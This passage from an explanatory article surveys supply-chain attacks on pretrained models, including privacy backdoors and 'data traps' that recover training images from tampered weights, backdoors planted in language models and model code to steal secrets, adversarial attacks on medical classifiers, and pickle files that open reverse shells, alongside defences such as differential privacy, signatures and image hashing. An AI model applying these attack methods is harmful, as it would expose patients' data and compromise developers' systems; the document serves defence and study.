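Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, made membership inference easier by training CLIP to do badly on 1,000 chosen images before release. They adjusted its weights to minimise

error on ordinary images − error on the chosen images

The model's error on one of the attacker's chosen images falls sharply if the developer later trains on that image, and stays high otherwise. The attacker queries the finished model with the image and compares the model's confidence with that of models trained with and without the image.

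| Data used for fine-tuning | AUC, honest source | AUC, tampered source | Training images found, honest source | Training images found, tampered source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.511 | 0.680 | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.612 | 0.748 | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.744 | 0.932 | 18.8% | 50.3% |

The last two columns show results when the attacker is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the images that were not in the training data. On ImageNet, tampering reduced the finished model's accuracy by only 0.16 points.

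Freezing the copied layers doesn't prevent this attack. When Wen and colleagues trained only the last layer on ImageNet, tampering raised the AUC from 0.595 to 0.914 but lowered accuracy by about three points.

The medical test used text. The researchers planted invented records linking fake patients to rare diseases in a collection of hospital notes, then fine-tuned a clinical language model on the collection. With language models, unlike image models, the supplier made the model memorise the chosen records before release. Fine-tuning then reinforced the chosen records that were in the developer's data, while the model tended to forget those that weren't. Tampering raised the AUC from 0.519 to 0.991.

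In another test on text, tampering also exposed records that the supplier had not chosen. The attack found about 66% of these records, compared with 5% when the source model had not been tampered with.

### Copying images into the weights

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, a different paper with the same main title, went further and recovered the images themselves. They built "data traps", units inside the source model that can each store a training image. A trap multiplies its input x by weights w, adds a constant b, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The supplier sets b so that very few images produce a positive output. When one such image, x̂, does, the training step changes the trap by

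change in w = −(learning rate) × (error signal) × x̂

change in b = −(learning rate) × (error signal)

Dividing the change in the weights by the change in b gives back x̂. Suppose the learning rate times the error signal is 5, and two pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.7. Their weights change by −1 and −3.5, and b changes by −5. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.7, which are the original pixel values.

Later images would normally blur this copy, so the trap has to switch itself off. After it captures x̂, its result for any later image x is lower by

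(learning rate) × (error signal) × (x̂·x + 1)

Here x̂·x is the sum of the products of matching pixels, so it can't be negative if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A large positive error signal therefore keeps the trap shut for the rest of training.

The error signal is positive if the model misclassifies the captured image. To make this likely, the supplier amplifies the trap's output until the model's answer is practically random. A random answer is nearly always wrong with 101 classes but right half the time with two, and when it is right, the trap can stay open and disrupt the network. A pneumonia model with a new, random last layer would therefore be a difficult target. Feng and Tramèr note that a supplier could instead publish a complete medical classifier for others to retrain, and so control the last layer too.

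Feng and Tramèr tested the attack on a vision transformer fine-tuned on Caltech 101, a collection of images of everyday objects. The attack recovered recognisable greyscale versions of some training images. The tampered model was only 82.6% accurate, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary one, partly because features and layers had been removed to make room for the traps. Feng and Tramèr suggest that a larger model could compensate, but a developer who compared the model they tested with an untampered one would probably choose the untampered one. They also reported only runs in which the traps did not ruin the model.

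### What the attacker needs

The attacks differ in what the supplier must have beforehand and how much access they need afterwards.

| Attack | What the supplier needs beforehand | Layers retrained in the tests | Access to the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, finding a person or group | Other images of the target | Upper layers only | Weights, or queries that return confidence scores |
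| Wen and colleagues, finding one image | That exact image | All layers, or only the last | Queries that return confidence scores |
| Feng and Tramèr, finding one image | That exact image | Upper layers only | Queries |
| Feng and Tramèr, copying images | A rough idea of what the private images look like | All layers | Weights |

Feng and Tramèr also recovered an image through queries alone, but only from a small, simple network. The attack took fewer than 10,000 queries, but it used arbitrary numbers as inputs, which a normal image service might not accept.

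Newer attacks on language models avoid some of these limits. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) targets federated learning, in which participants share weight updates but not their data. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the training samples without reducing the model's performance, and also worked with LoRA. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) puts the attack in the code that comes with a model. When the developer runs this code, it finds secrets such as passwords for online services and makes the model memorise them. The attacker later extracts them by querying the model.

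Image models can also store private data for later retrieval. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) covertly trained classifiers and segmentation models to output stored training images when given a special pattern. This attack requires influence over the training on private data, so altering a source model's weights beforehand is not enough.

### What differential privacy guarantees

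Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M satisfies it if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

P means probability, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an image was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the finished model can raise that to at most 73% with ε = 1, or 99.99% with ε = 9.

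The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is called DP-SGD:

1. Calculate a separate correction to the weights for each image in the batch.
2. Shrink any correction that exceeds a fixed size.
3. Add the corrections together, with random noise.
4. Change the weights by the result, and repeat.

The differential privacy guarantee holds for any starting weights, including tampered ones. But developers often choose a large ε because they expect the actual leak to be far below the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that this expectation can be wrong when the source model has been tampered with. They modified the model so that one chosen image changed a few weights that no other training image affected, which made that image easier to detect through the noise. The leak then reached roughly two thirds to three quarters of the limit.

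Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found a similar effect when they trained whole networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 10. They could demonstrate a leak equivalent to ε = 0.69 with ordinary random starting weights, and to ε = 4.96 with starting weights chosen to make one image stand out. This raises the factor e^ε in the definition from about 2 to about 140. A developer who doesn't trust the supplier should therefore choose ε as if the whole theoretical leak could happen.

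The standard guarantee also covers only one image at a time. If a person has ten images in the dataset, applying the definition ten times turns a guarantee of ε = 1 per image into ε = 10 for that person. This matters for attacks like Tian and colleagues', which target a person rather than a single image. A hospital can address this by treating all of a patient's images as one record, but it then has to limit their combined influence, which is likely to reduce accuracy further.

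### The cost in accuracy on chest X-rays

Researchers have measured the cost of differential privacy on medical images, using honest source models. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, fine-tuned a ConvNeXt network on five chest X-ray datasets. These are the average AUCs:

| Starting weights | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
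|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| ImageNet | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| DINOv3 | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Chest X-rays, with private pretraining | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |

The ImageNet model's AUC fell by 0.12 even at the weakest privacy setting, whereas the AUC of the model pretrained on chest X-rays fell by only 0.05 at the strictest. A model already trained on X-rays needs less adjustment, so the noise does less harm. The difference was largest on the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, where the strictest setting reduced the ImageNet model's AUC from 0.885 to 0.594.

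Pretraining on X-rays also creates a privacy risk, because those images come from patients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also applied differential privacy during pretraining, with ε just under 8. This lowered the final AUC by about 0.05 under private fine-tuning, but the model still outperformed the model pretrained on ImageNet at every privacy setting on all five datasets.

LoRA recovered some of the lost accuracy. It trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, so DP-SGD adds noise to fewer of them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested LoRA on two datasets, where it raised the ImageNet model's AUC by an average of 0.10. With X-ray pretraining and the strictest privacy setting, LoRA's AUC on the two datasets was only 0.018 and 0.025 below that of full fine-tuning without differential privacy.

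Performance also differed between groups of patients. Under the strictest setting, every pretrained model was least accurate for patients aged 70 or over. Averaged over the worst-performing group in each dataset, the AUC was 0.613 for the ImageNet model and 0.782 for the model pretrained on X-rays. A hospital that chooses ε from the overall AUC could therefore miss much poorer results for its oldest patients.

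## How likely are these attacks, and what can users of public models do?

Attackers upload malicious models to public sites, but the cases documented by security researchers involve harmful code in the model file rather than a backdoor in the weights. There seems to be no publicly confirmed attack on a hospital, drone or face recognition system through weights inherited from a public model. The easiest precautions are to use a file format that can't run code and to get weights from their original publisher. Neither precaution stops an attacker from downloading the same public model and using it to prepare adversarial examples.

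### Who gains from fooling a medical model?

The best-developed case for concern is financial. In a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out that US insurers process billions of medical claims a year, increasingly with machine learning, and that many doctors and hospitals already adjust what they submit to get paid. They call medical fraud a $250 billion industry. Some of these adjustments are not clearly fraud. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably reject that combination. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

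Images could become part of the same contest. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier calls the photograph malignant. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a picture of someone else's cancer, but the insurer could catch this by checking whose skin it is. X-rays, retinal photographs and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018). A faint adversarial change would pass the check because the picture would still show the right patient. If the dermatologist altered only borderline cases, a human reviewer would struggle to say the diagnosis was wrong.

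A drug company might also alter scans so that tumours seem to shrink after treatment. An insurer that has to pay for surgery whenever a classifier finds eye disease might alter images of mild cases so that the classifier misses them.

The 2018 paper also tested such attacks on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. An attack with access to the model's weights cut its accuracy from 94.9% to zero, and one with only a separately trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate cut it to 15.1%. Bortsova and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind gave the surrogate the same training data as the target, which makes the attack easier.

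A visible patch computed on the surrogate and pasted onto the X-rays also worked, lowering the AUC from 0.937 to 0.004. A patch taken from a real X-ray lowered it to 0.539, so covering part of the image accounted for much of the drop, but only the computed patch reversed the model's ranking. The same patch works on every image, so an eye doctor could stick it on the camera lens without editing any files.

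Finlayson and colleagues report that nearly all the most successful published methods in medical imaging were built by fine-tuning one of a few ImageNet models. An attacker who prepares for a few architectures therefore has a fair chance of matching the target model's.

### Why such attacks may be rare

Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, answers "Nowhere close!" when asked whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. He worries more about models used on patients unlike those in their training data, or models that pick up misleading clues. He considered attacks on images not very realistic at the time because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve anything. That reason gets weaker as insurers and regulators adopt these classifiers.

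He also thinks few people would use such attacks to hurt patients. People had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, and he saw little sign that anyone wanted to do it.

He also expects that doctors would hesitate to submit an obviously faked image but would be comfortable rotating one or choosing the most favourable of several. Such tricks can fool a classifier without a surrogate or any knowledge of ImageNet models. If he is right, the most common manipulation of medical images will depend little on the weaknesses that a classifier inherits from its source model.

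An outsider also has to get the altered image into the system. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Someone who can read those images can't necessarily replace them, and an intruder who can replace them has simpler options, such as swapping two patients' scans or demanding a ransom. Bortsova and colleagues argue, however, that faint noise is easier to produce than a convincing fake tumour, which gives an intruder who wants to go unnoticed a reason to use adversarial examples.

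A backdoor in a source model requires more of the attacker. The hospital has to choose the tampered model, the backdoor has to survive retraining, and someone has to present the trigger to the finished system. In Matsuo and Takemoto's study, the attacker could not choose which diagnosis the trigger would produce. *Poison-then-Hide* lets attackers choose the result if they can foresee the task. Its tampered model can pass as an ordinary ImageNet model, so avoiding models that look suspiciously specialised does not protect a developer.

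Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes an attack that works best when the attacker knows roughly how the model will later be used. The article notes that suppliers often learn this from their clients. A contractor is therefore better placed to carry out the attack than an anonymous uploader.

The three applications differ in how easily an attacker can control the input. Face recognition is probably the most realistic target because an attacker can wear the trigger in front of the camera, although the tampered source model would have to be a face model. To fool a drone, an attacker would have to put the trigger on the ground where the drone can see it, and few people other than an arsonist or a hostile army would gain from hiding a fire. For X-rays, the most likely attacker is someone who already handles the images.

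Human review should catch some errors, but it is an uncertain safeguard. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* leaves the effect of adversarial images on radiologists' own diagnoses to future work. Review also can't catch an error in a scan that nobody looks at because the model has classified it as normal.

### Harmful code in model files

The attacks that do happen are cruder. Many models come as *pickle* files, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Python runs these instructions when it loads the file, and an attacker can add others. For example, the added instructions can open a *reverse shell*, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's computer.

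*Models Are Codes* (2024) reported 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 105,000 models uploaded there between late March and early May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One of these was disguised as a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained a single command, which opened a reverse shell. It was downloaded 108 times in three days.

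The harmful code can also be in a separate file distributed with the model. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, May 2026) describes a repository that copied an OpenAI release and included a loading script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The page showed over 200,000 downloads, which HiddenLayer at first said was probably inflated.

Some reports give much larger numbers. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700. Most warnings of this kind may be false alarms. When Ali and Case ran four ordinary scanners on 10,000 models, 565 were flagged, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious.

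Ordinary scanners search a file for functions on a blacklist. As ReversingLabs, a security company, explains, attackers can use functions that the list has missed. Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, runs the model and watches what it does to the computer. They compared it with four scanners on their 41 finds and on an independent set of test files:

| Tool | Malicious uploads found, of 41 | Malicious test files found, of 84 | False alarms on 252 harmless files |
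|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score on the uploads is weak evidence of its accuracy, because ModelShield was the tool that found them. It missed 37 test files, 23 of which did something harmless when run, such as printing a message. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of tool. A typical scan with their tool takes 12 seconds, so time is not a major obstacle.

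None of these tools can find a backdoor in the weights, because it changes only the results of multiplications. The backdoored model opens no connections and reads no files that a clean model wouldn't. Safer file formats can't detect the backdoor either. SafeTensors stores only weights, which stops a file from running code, but those weights can still contain a backdoor.

### No confirmed attack through weights

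Claims that weight attacks have already happened tend to rest on demonstrations. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that the risk "has already happened in the wild" and gives PoisonGPT as the example. PoisonGPT was a demonstration that put a language model with planted falsehoods on a public site. It shows that a tampered model can get onto such a site, but not that a criminal has used one.

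The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, because a pneumonia missed by a backdoored X-ray model looks like an ordinary mistake, whereas a stolen password leaves traces that an investigator can follow. Still, attackers have a good reason to prefer malicious code in the model file to a backdoor, since the code works as soon as someone loads the file, on any victim's computer, whatever the model is for.

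### Checking where the weights came from

Users of public models rarely check them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged, and found 3,757 of them in 5,040 projects. None of the recurring patterns in that code included a step to verify a model's origin, and some developers had explicitly turned on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code. Since a flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious (the most-referenced one is a test model from Hugging Face itself), these findings are better evidence that users are careless than that malicious models are widely used.

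A digital signature makes the check possible:

1. The publisher computes a *hash* of the weights file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight.
2. The publisher encodes the hash with a secret key, which produces the signature.
3. The user computes the hash of the downloaded file and uses the publisher's public key to confirm that the signature matches it.

Checking the publisher's signature on a model would stop the simplest version of Matsuo and Takemoto's attack, in which someone downloads a clean ImageNet network, plants a backdoor and uploads the result under a familiar name. The check takes a few seconds, but it works only if the publisher signs its models and the user gets the public key from somewhere other than the download page. An unsigned hash on that page protects only against a damaged download, because whoever replaced the file could replace the hash too.

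A valid signature proves who released a model's weights, but not how the weights were trained. It therefore doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher, or against an honest one that started from someone else's tampered model. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, and most derivatives of one popular flagged model had kept its unsafe file format. A hospital should ask for a model's whole ancestry, not just the last company to retrain it.

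### Moving away from public ImageNet models

A hospital could start from a model pretrained on X-rays instead of natural images. This may help accuracy and privacy, but there is little evidence that it makes attacks harder, and an attacker can download a public X-ray model too. A little-known medical model may also come from a less reliable publisher than the standard ImageNet networks do.

The main advantage of pretraining a private model is that attackers would not have the weights. Few hospitals have enough images to do this. A group of hospitals might manage it together, but each member would hold a copy of the weights that could leak.

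Keeping the rest of the design secret is easier. Bortsova and colleagues recommend against building medical systems only from standard parts and public data, and against disclosing the specifications. Their own retina results showed that this gives limited protection while the source weights are public. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to judge a diagnostic model, because they need to know how it works.

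### Testing the finished model

A developer can carry out the attacker's cheapest attack before an attacker does:

1. Use the public source model to compute faint changes that disturb its features, both for single images and as one universal pattern.
2. Add them to test images that the developer kept out of training, and add random noise of the same strength to another copy of those images.
3. Count the changed predictions separately for each class, so that a large "normal" class can't hide missed emergencies.
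4. Repeat the count with simple marks, such as small squares and everyday objects, and compare the results with those of a model built from a different source.

Bortsova and colleagues advise varying the surrogate's architecture and training data, because a test with one surrogate can be misleading. The main difficulty is the expertise this testing requires. Finlayson and colleagues observed that hospitals rely heavily on physician-researchers to develop imaging systems, and that these doctors tend to lack computational training.

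The test helps show how well the model resists adversarial examples, but it can do little to rule out a backdoor, because nobody can try every possible trigger and most existing detectors missed the one in *Poison-then-Hide*. If the model resists adversarial examples poorly, the developer can train it on the hospital's own images to resist them better, but this makes it somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical problem, since protecting against a possible attacker would mean more wrong diagnoses for actual patients.

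### Protecting the images

Hashes can protect images as well as weights. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues propose that a scanner compute and securely store a hash of each image at capture. The system computes the hash again before the model analyses the image, and if the two differ, the file has been changed. The method doesn't depend on recognising any particular attack, so a cleverer perturbation can't evade it.

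Routine processing such as resizing also changes an image's hash, so the hospital has to keep the raw image and process it on a computer it trusts. Hashing doesn't catch a patch on the lens or a pair of patterned glasses, because these are part of the image the camera records. It therefore helps much less for face recognition and drones, where the attacker can change the scene itself, than it does for X-rays.

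Hospitals would also have to change their software, which they do slowly. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a disease classification from 1978, although a revision had existed since 1990. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that switching cost major health centres up to $20 million each.

A hospital could also run a detector like the one from Ma and colleagues on every incoming image, though the detector may fail against an attacker who knows about it.

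### What the law and official guidance say

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", which include inherited weights. As adopted in 2024, the high-risk category covers many medical devices and systems that identify people remotely by their faces. It also covers systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services, which might include a drone's classifier.

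The Act doesn't specify which tests a supplier must run or what success rate is acceptable. Under its original timetable, these duties would apply from August 2026 to uses such as face identification and emergency dispatch, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so buyers should ask suppliers which date they are working to.

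In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices in June 2025. It recommends that manufacturers analyse likely threats, test the device's security and supply a list of its software components, including those from other companies. US law already requires such a list for new devices that can connect to the internet. A hospital could ask the manufacturer to include the source model and its publisher in that list. In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on devices that use AI, which lists data poisoning, model evasion and data leakage among the threats to consider. Neither guidance document binds manufacturers as a law does.

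NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is also voluntary. It is mainly useful to buyers as a vocabulary they share with suppliers. For example, a supplier can state in a contract that it has tested for evasion with black-box access or checked the source model for poisoning, and both sides will know what that means.

Finlayson and colleagues warned in 2019 that premature rules could lock hospitals into a mistaken idea of the threat, and that withholding vulnerable models until they can resist attacks might do patients more harm than good. They preferred small steps such as hashing images at capture, which regulators could add to existing rules for hospital laboratories.
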